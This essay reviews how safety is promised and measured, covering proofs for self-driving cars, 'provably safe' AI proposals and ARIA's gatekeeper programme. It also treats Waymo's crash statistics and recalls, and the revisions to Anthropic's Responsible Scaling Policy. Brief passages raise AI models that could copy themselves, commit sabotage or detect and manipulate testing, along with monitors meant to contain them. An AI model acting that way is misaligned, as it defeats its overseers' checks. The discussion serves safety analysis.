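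The car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and the driver in front may have fitted better ones. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but doubt that this is true of every vehicle on the road. Sensor readings also contain random errors, and no filtering can eliminate the tiny chance of a run of bad readings long enough to cause a crash.

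Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. The formula is based on where the two cars come to rest, but they can collide before that. If a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², they stop in 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres, ignoring response time. But the rear car is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 metres in that time, so it would hit the front car after about 0.7 seconds. The 2017 proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, which excludes this case. They extended the formula to cover it.

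When values are uncertain, one option is to pick a "worst case" that nearly always holds. Koopman and colleagues object that this "simply buries the problem". They would divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry level roads or wet roads with gentle slopes, with firm limits for each. The proof applies in full within each set. The probability then concerns whether the car has correctly recognised the conditions it is in.

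As with mobile robots, any proof has to assume something about how others will move. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, makes the same point. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, requires developers of safety models in general to account for the reasonably foreseeable actions of other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake. The standard lists the kinds of assumption to make but does not set their values.

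A maker can weaken the promise by changing the model's parameter values. If it lowers the assumed braking of the front car from 8 to 7 m/s², the safe gap in the example shrinks from 83 to 75 metres. The car is then unprotected against some harder braking that it could previously handle, but the maker can still truthfully say that the car never causes an accident as the model defines it. Comparing two such promises therefore requires the parameter values as well as the wording.

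### From driving to advanced AI

Physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a much more ambitious proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that people should build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can do, so that it provably meets human requirements, and that no other path guarantees control over it. Even a proof that is extremely hard to find is easy to check, so people could let a powerful AI they don't trust search for the proof, then check the result with a small program they do trust.

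In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration with a neural network that had learned to add numbers, though nobody could tell how by looking at it. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark suggested that general AI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Going from addition to safety is a big step, however, because there is no definition of not harming people comparable to the agreed definition of correct addition.

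*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out what such a proof would need. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that balances supply and demand on a national electricity grid, the world model would contain the power stations, the lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and the verifier might certify that the chance of leaving this range is below one in a million per year. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. If a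 storm brings down a combination of lines that the model left out, the grid may fail even though the certificate contains no error.

The paper grades each of the three parts by strength. The weakest verifiers offer no quantitative guarantee, stronger ones rely on increasingly systematic testing, and the strongest provide a formal proof. The definition also allows a guarantee to be a bound on a probability, which is weaker than what Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for a year earlier. A single blackout would refute a proof that blackouts can't happen, but it would not refute a certificate that their probability is at most one in a million per year. The change is plain from the definition, but the word "guaranteed" in the title could still mislead someone who reads no further.

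### Objections to proving AI safe

Andrew Dickson set out the best-known objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof needs rules to reason from, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing comparable to the complete sets of rules in software and mathematics. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

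*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that some of the proposed proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It notes that researchers are still finding RNA in the human gut whose function they don't know.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on AI systems that plan with learned world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. For example, a power grid model that is right on 364 days of the year may be wrong on the day of a storm. Specifications also have limits, which *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young) argues are fundamental. It reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, which means that no known method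 solves every case quickly.

Critics often cite the halting problem, the classic result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever finish. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify. This is a good answer to the halting problem, and it also greatly weakens the objection from Young's result, since both results concern the hardest cases. It doesn't help much with biology, which nobody designed. Another commenter, a self-described enthusiast for software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

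Omohundro also predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 and that this would make many more safety applications possible. AI did become that good at proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years, but it is confined to software, where the rules are complete. A proof that a library can't be made to leak a password does not show that the library does its job correctly, let alone that the AI that wrote the proof is safe. Better theorem provers also do not supply the rules and data that Dickson said were missing.

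### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme, initially directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. *Safeguarded AI*, an early description of the programme, promised to develop the safety standards needed for "transformational AI". ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model, and to offer guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

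The programme has since changed. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for applications in the physical world and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

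Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for the new direction: AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

By late 2026, ARIA had closed some of its theory projects and continued others. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA had also awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

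ARIA announced each of these changes, gave reasons and kept the original thesis online. The new aim is narrower. A gatekeeper was supposed to stand between a powerful AI and the world, while verified software only makes the world harder to attack. A verified firewall will not stop an AI from giving a hospital disastrous advice, a danger the gatekeeper was meant to cover. ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper for reasons other than a failed trial. The thesis still includes power grids and medical devices as later goals, so Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world remain largely untested.

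### The risk that moves into the assumptions

A proof does not make the residual risk disappear, but it does tie it to particular assumptions. Suppose a proof shows that no harm occurs as long as three assumptions are true. Harm is then possible only if at least one of them is false, so

P(harm) ≤ P(first is false) + P(second is false) + P(third is false)

If a safety proof depends on three assumptions that are false in one hour out of ten thousand, one in a million and one in a hundred million, the chance of harm in any hour is at most about one in 9,900. Almost all of that comes from the first assumption, so making the other two more reliable would barely lower the bound. The actual rate of harm will usually be lower, because when the car in front brakes harder than the proof assumes, the car behind often has enough room to stop.

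Each assumption can then be checked separately. For RSS, engineers can measure how hard cars brake on the road and test the sensors against recordings. For AI, Ammann wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions and monitors that compare what happens in operation with what the world model predicts. She also points out that people need a way to know that a proof applies to the system they have. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA requires proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system, which can expose false or unstated assumptions.

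Such a search can never be complete, and people outside the original team may be better at it. Mobileye's researchers published their formula and its assumptions in 2017. Two years later, a joint project with outside engineers reported that two cars could pass the formula's test and still collide halfway through braking.

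## Self-driving cars that must be safer than human drivers

Governments' rules compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and mostly don't require manufacturers to prove that the cars are safe. Some rules openly allow for deaths as long as there are fewer than with human drivers. Road-safety campaigns and car makers used more absolute language earlier.

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured on the roads. Drivers will always make mistakes, so the policy makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing anyone. Vision Zero is a goal rather than an absolute guarantee, so a death means the goal has not been met but does not break a promise. Companies took up the language. General Motors said in 2017 that it wanted a future with "zero crashes, zero emissions and zero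 congestion". Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, writes that it is committed to Vision Zero.

Volvo came closer to a guarantee because it named a date. It said that by 2020 nobody should be "killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo". Volvo called this a vision, and it covered only people inside the car, not pedestrians. In March 2019, the company announced that it would limit its new cars to 180 km/h and conceded that technology alone would not reduce deaths and serious injuries to zero. It named speeding, intoxication and distraction as the remaining problems.

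### What the rules require

In 2017, a German ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry to advise on automated driving put the absolute aim and the weaker condition in the same rule. Koopman and Widen (2024) quote the rule in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Its long-term objective is to prevent harm to people completely, but it allows a system to be licensed if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this "a positive balance of risks", and the German car industry has since used it as its main guide to acceptable safety. Under the next rule, risks that technology cannot avoid are acceptable if the balance is positive. The rules therefore allow automated cars to cause deaths, as long as human drivers would have caused more. Because a system only has to promise the reduction in harm, a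 forecast is enough for a licence.

In 2020, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries adopted UN Regulation No. 157 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under the regulation, these systems "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This covers more kinds of harm than a 2019 framework document, which applied the same test only to accidents that injure or kill.

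The sentence sounds nearly absolute until one asks which collisions are preventable. For a slower car that cuts in ahead, the regulation answers with a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact, t, satisfies

t > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate of 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take full effect. If the gap is closing at 20 km/h, t must be more than about 0.8 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 metres. A driver who cuts in closer than that may cause a crash that the regulation permits. This makes the UN sentence a conditional guarantee, much like Mobileye's promise never to cause an accident.

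The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, gives a probabilistic target only in a footnote. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, and the footnote gives an "indicative" rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk. A thousand vehicles each running ten hours a day would operate for 3.65 million hours a year, so at the indicative rate there would be about one death every two years and nine months. That rate is a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁹ per hour that Mobileye's researchers had set for accidents caused by sensing mistakes and other faults.

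Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ...". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first condition is stricter than the German one, because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. But careful and competent drivers have fatal crashes too, so the Act also permits some deaths.

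The UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June and explains that the central requirement is for manufacturers to demonstrate, with a safety case, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one of the two regulations, which also requires a safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles enter service, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

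The other regulation was not yet formally in place in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of a framework and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology. A test of unreasonable risk allows crashes if the manufacturer has persuaded the authorities to accept the risk of them.

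None of these texts withdrew an earlier promise of zero accidents. They come from different bodies, cover different vehicles, and included their exceptions from the start. The German commission is the most candid of these bodies because it states its aim of preventing all harm alongside the lower condition for a licence.

### How to calculate a positive risk balance

A positive risk balance requires a harm rate for the machine and a harm rate for people who drive in the same conditions. Suppose that analysts divide driving into settings, such as motorways and city streets. In setting i, human drivers cause h_i injuries per million miles and the machine causes m_i. The machine does a share w_i of its driving there. The balance is

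B = Σ w_i × (h_i − m_i)

If B is greater than zero, the machine causes less harm than people would have caused on the same trips.

The human average must be weighted by where the machine itself drives. In an invented example, people cause one injury per million miles on motorways and five in cities, and drive the same distance in both, so their average is three. A robotaxi that drives only on motorways and causes two injuries per million miles looks a third safer than the average driver, but it is twice as dangerous as human drivers on motorways. A fivefold gap is realistic, since Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

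Analysts must also decide how to count injuries of different severity. They can give each level of severity a weight, so that one death counts for some number of broken arms, or they can calculate a separate balance for each level. The second method avoids an argument about the weights but may give conflicting answers.

### Waymo's comparison

The largest published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy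 districts have more crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Most of these counts are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes, which it gives both as percentages and as numbers of crashes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, and allow only for chance in Waymo's own count. They are widest for the rarest outcomes, but even the lower end for serious injuries is a reduction of 85%, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. The intervals do not cover errors in the comparison itself, such as a human rate that is too high because the roads differ.

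*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

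### How the comparison changes the answer

Comparing Waymo with a safer group of human drivers reduces its advantage, but only slightly in the one case with good data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people in newer cars with modern safety features. The second comparison is more demanding because it leaves out old cars without automatic emergency braking. Nobody has a comparable figure for the British standard. Waymo explains that crash records sometimes show who was drunk, but mileage records do not show how far sober and attentive people drove, so it can't calculate a local crash rate for them.

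The choice of city affects the comparison more. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Using the wrong city's benchmark would therefore greatly misstate how Waymo compares with local drivers.

The measured reduction in crashes also depends on how severe the crashes are. IIHS found a reduction of 68% for all crashes worth reporting to the police and 81% for crashes with injuries. In Waymo's data, the reduction rises from 82% for crashes with any injury to 95% for those with serious injuries. A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers as its improvement over human drivers.

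Differences in crash reporting can reverse the comparison with human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS, while companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it enters a car park. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. If the same share held for Waymo, counting every report would turn its 68% reduction into an increase of almost 50%. Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes by assuming that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

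The comparison leaves out some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crash reports, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, so a crash like this can be excluded even if it happens on an ordinary street. The company's reason is fair, since police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But neither side of the comparison therefore measures how often a driver causes a crash between other people.

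The mix of crash types can also mislead. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of human injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark and nearly half of Waymo's own. Yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the benchmark. Their share is larger because other types fell even more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, without needing their mileage, and acknowledges that this method cannot measure crash rates.

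### Too few miles to judge deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet must drive to prove itself on deaths. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with the more exact 2.996 in place of 3, the distance without a death is

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

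A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Even a much safer car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is about 22% for a car twice as safe and 55% for one five times as safe. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need 8.8 billion miles, in which it would have about 96 deaths.

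Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but they don't settle the matter because that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one death in the record, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later case in Dallas, where a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. An analyst could exclude deaths that the Waymo did not cause, but would then have to exclude the same kind of death from the human drivers' record.

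The human death rate also varies by country. Koopman and Widen put it at one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. To show that it matched human drivers, a self-driving car would have to travel about 222 million miles without a death in the United States and 575 million in the United Kingdom. A car that just matched American drivers would be 2.6 times as deadly per mile as British traffic.

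Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its data do support the claim that its cars have fewer crashes with serious injury or death, combined, than human drivers. The company also points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulation covers only crashes that people had. Koopman and Widen warn that a bad software update could put the same new fault into every car at once. Old human crashes would contain no example of that fault.

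### School buses and other federal cases

Waymo's cars developed such a fault in 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars were already designed not to block buses. After the change, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

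Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. In December its safety board reviewed the problem, considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall.

The incidents continued after the software fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", an error the software fix could not have prevented, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus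 during the same stop.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos to find out whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished the repair. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

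Another inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026), concerns a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off on 23 January. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before contact, and that an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. Even if that is right, a careful driver might have approached more slowly, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars in view. The investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough for driving near a school at drop-off time.

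In May Waymo issued another recall, covering 3,791 vehicles that might drive into flooded roads (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show how the cars perform there.

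### Negligence behind a good average

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but the rest all happen because the cars roll through stop signs. Most people would object to both, and a court would ask why the car did something that would be negligent for a human driver. An average can also hide a transfer of risk, for instance if self-driving cars save a thousand occupants but kill a hundred more pedestrians.

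Waymo's data are good evidence, at least for that company, that self-driving cars do not protect their passengers by putting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists at greater risk. Its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, a larger reduction than for injuries overall. Crashes that injure cyclists are down by 86% and those that injure motorcyclists by 82%. However, the published figures do not separate children from adults, so they can't rule out a shift in risk from one to the other.

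Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a car's other safety features make up for a bad automated driver. Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, so a car that has it can be safer than the average vehicle on the road even if its automated driver causes some new crashes. The same car would be safer with a person at the wheel. A risk subsidy is unlikely to explain Waymo's results, because Waymo's advantage hardly shrinks in the insurance comparison with newer cars.

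Their worry about negligence holds up much better. The school-bus fault caused no crashes, so it did not affect the comparison. Even one serious injury to a child would barely have changed the result, raising Waymo's serious crashes from three to four and lowering its reduction from 95% to 93%. Waymo's recall announcement, quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), began with how proud the company was of its record. That record was real, but NHTSA's focus on specific defects drew attention to a danger that was not visible in the average.

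### Waiting costs lives too

The usual reply is that human drivers keep killing people while regulators wait for a better machine. Kalra and David Groves modelled this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for RAND. In their model, releasing cars only slightly safer than people generally saved more lives in the long run than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. Waymo cites the study for this finding. By the company's own figures, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles its cars have driven.

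This is a strong argument against taking Waymo's whole fleet off the road. It does little to excuse the fault with school buses, because Waymo repaired the software in a few weeks while its cars kept driving. The argument is also weaker for a new company with no record, whose cars may be worse than human drivers at first. Koopman and Widen point to a death during a test drive in 2018, which happened far sooner than would be expected at the human death rate. People on the road today would bear that risk, without having been asked, for the benefit of people on the road later. The public may also tolerate less risk than the calculation assumes. In one study that Koopman and Widen cite, people would tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one that was about a hundred times as safe.

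### Limits for each setting

One remedy is to require a positive balance for every group and every setting, so that a good result on motorways can't offset a bad one outside schools. In the formula, m_i must then be no higher than h_i for every i, whereas before only the weighted sum mattered. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before.

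Each setting needs enough data of its own. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash that injures a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. A fleet would have to drive almost 9 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse, and by mid-2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million in Atlanta. The distance would be far greater for serious injuries near schools, and too great to achieve for deaths. Waymo says it does not divide its results further because doing so would reduce their statistical power.

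Rules of conduct can cover some settings that produce too little data for crash statistics. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving by the computer and compliance with industry safety standards to count separately from total harm. Illegal passes of stopped school buses are much more common than crashes at school buses, and cameras on the buses record the passes. If a fleet met 3,000 stopped buses and illegally passed none of them, the rule of three would put its rate of illegal passes below one in a thousand. A regulator could repeat that check after every major software release.

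Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which American companies do not have to report. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current system too weak to monitor a large expansion of self-driving cars, even though his institute's study found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers.

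## Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short

Waymo can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. AI developers have no such record for the harms that worry them most, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, instead made a promise about its own conduct. It would stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic published this pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, revised the policy several times, and dropped the pledge in February 2026.

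### The first version

The policy covers only catastrophes. Anthropic's examples in version 1.0 were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

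Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. The company could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

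A pause only helps if the company notices the danger in time. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It wanted the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one check would have four times as much effective compute at the next, which is still a third below the danger level. This safety margin is reliable only if the tests can measure dangerous abilities that precisely.

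In a sentence that sounds almost absolute, Anthropic committed not to deploy ASL-3 models until thorough testing "finds no risk of catastrophe". The policy expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic, but a clean result after that can't rule out a rare failure. The pledge as a whole covered Anthropic's conduct, so training a dangerous model without the required safeguards would have broken it, but a catastrophe alone would not have. Anthropic could also change the policy, as long as its board approved and the company published the change before acting on it.

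### A wider exception for competitors

Under Version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It could do so only if AI would help in the defence, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic also stated in a footnote that it would ignore the effects of other companies' models when measuring how much danger its own model added, because the fact that those models were dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own to be.

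Version 2.0, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Williams and Freund quote the new footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

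If a rival released a poorly protected model that could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon, version 1.0 would still have required Anthropic to hold back an equally dangerous model until its own safeguards were ready. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could release its own model with weaker safeguards.

Readers could easily miss this change. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes back to 2023. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic describes the "most notable changes" at length and states that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it does not mention the wider exception. The footnote was public, but of all the changes to the policy, this one best fits the description of a quiet weakening.

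Anthropic was more open about other changes. In version 2.0 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold safety margin, because its tests could not measure one reliably. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that its latest tests at the time had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the warning signs for each safety level before reaching the level below it.

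Version 2.2, of May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that run the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor and said that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. But if one of these employees sold the weights, that would not show that the company had missed its standard.

In version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contains the central pledge, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under the policy, if safeguards fell short, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until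 security was sufficient.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| Version | If safeguards fall short | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
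| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic will pause training or delay release | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | It will not train or deploy dangerous models | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general pledge to pause | It will delay if it clearly leads, or if it falls short of competitors who have all shown that they are careful |
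| 3.4 (July 2026) | It "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

The difference is clearest in security. Version 2.2 required at least protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 lists this protection only among the recommendations, as roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

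The recommendations also replace fixed safety levels with a requirement that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic had come to find lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good enough, and would like outside bodies to decide. Until they do, the company that writes the argument also judges it, much as whoever writes a safety case under the car standard UL 4600 decides what "safe" means.

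Anthropic declines three times to guarantee a result. It expects to keep stopping amateurs from making known chemical and biological weapons with its models, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It expects to be able to argue that its models will not commit serious sabotage, but makes no guarantee about a technology that may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". It writes of models that could automate research that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

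All three statements are reasonable. No developer can be certain that its safeguards will defeat every attacker. But Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and a company can keep that pledge whatever attackers do.

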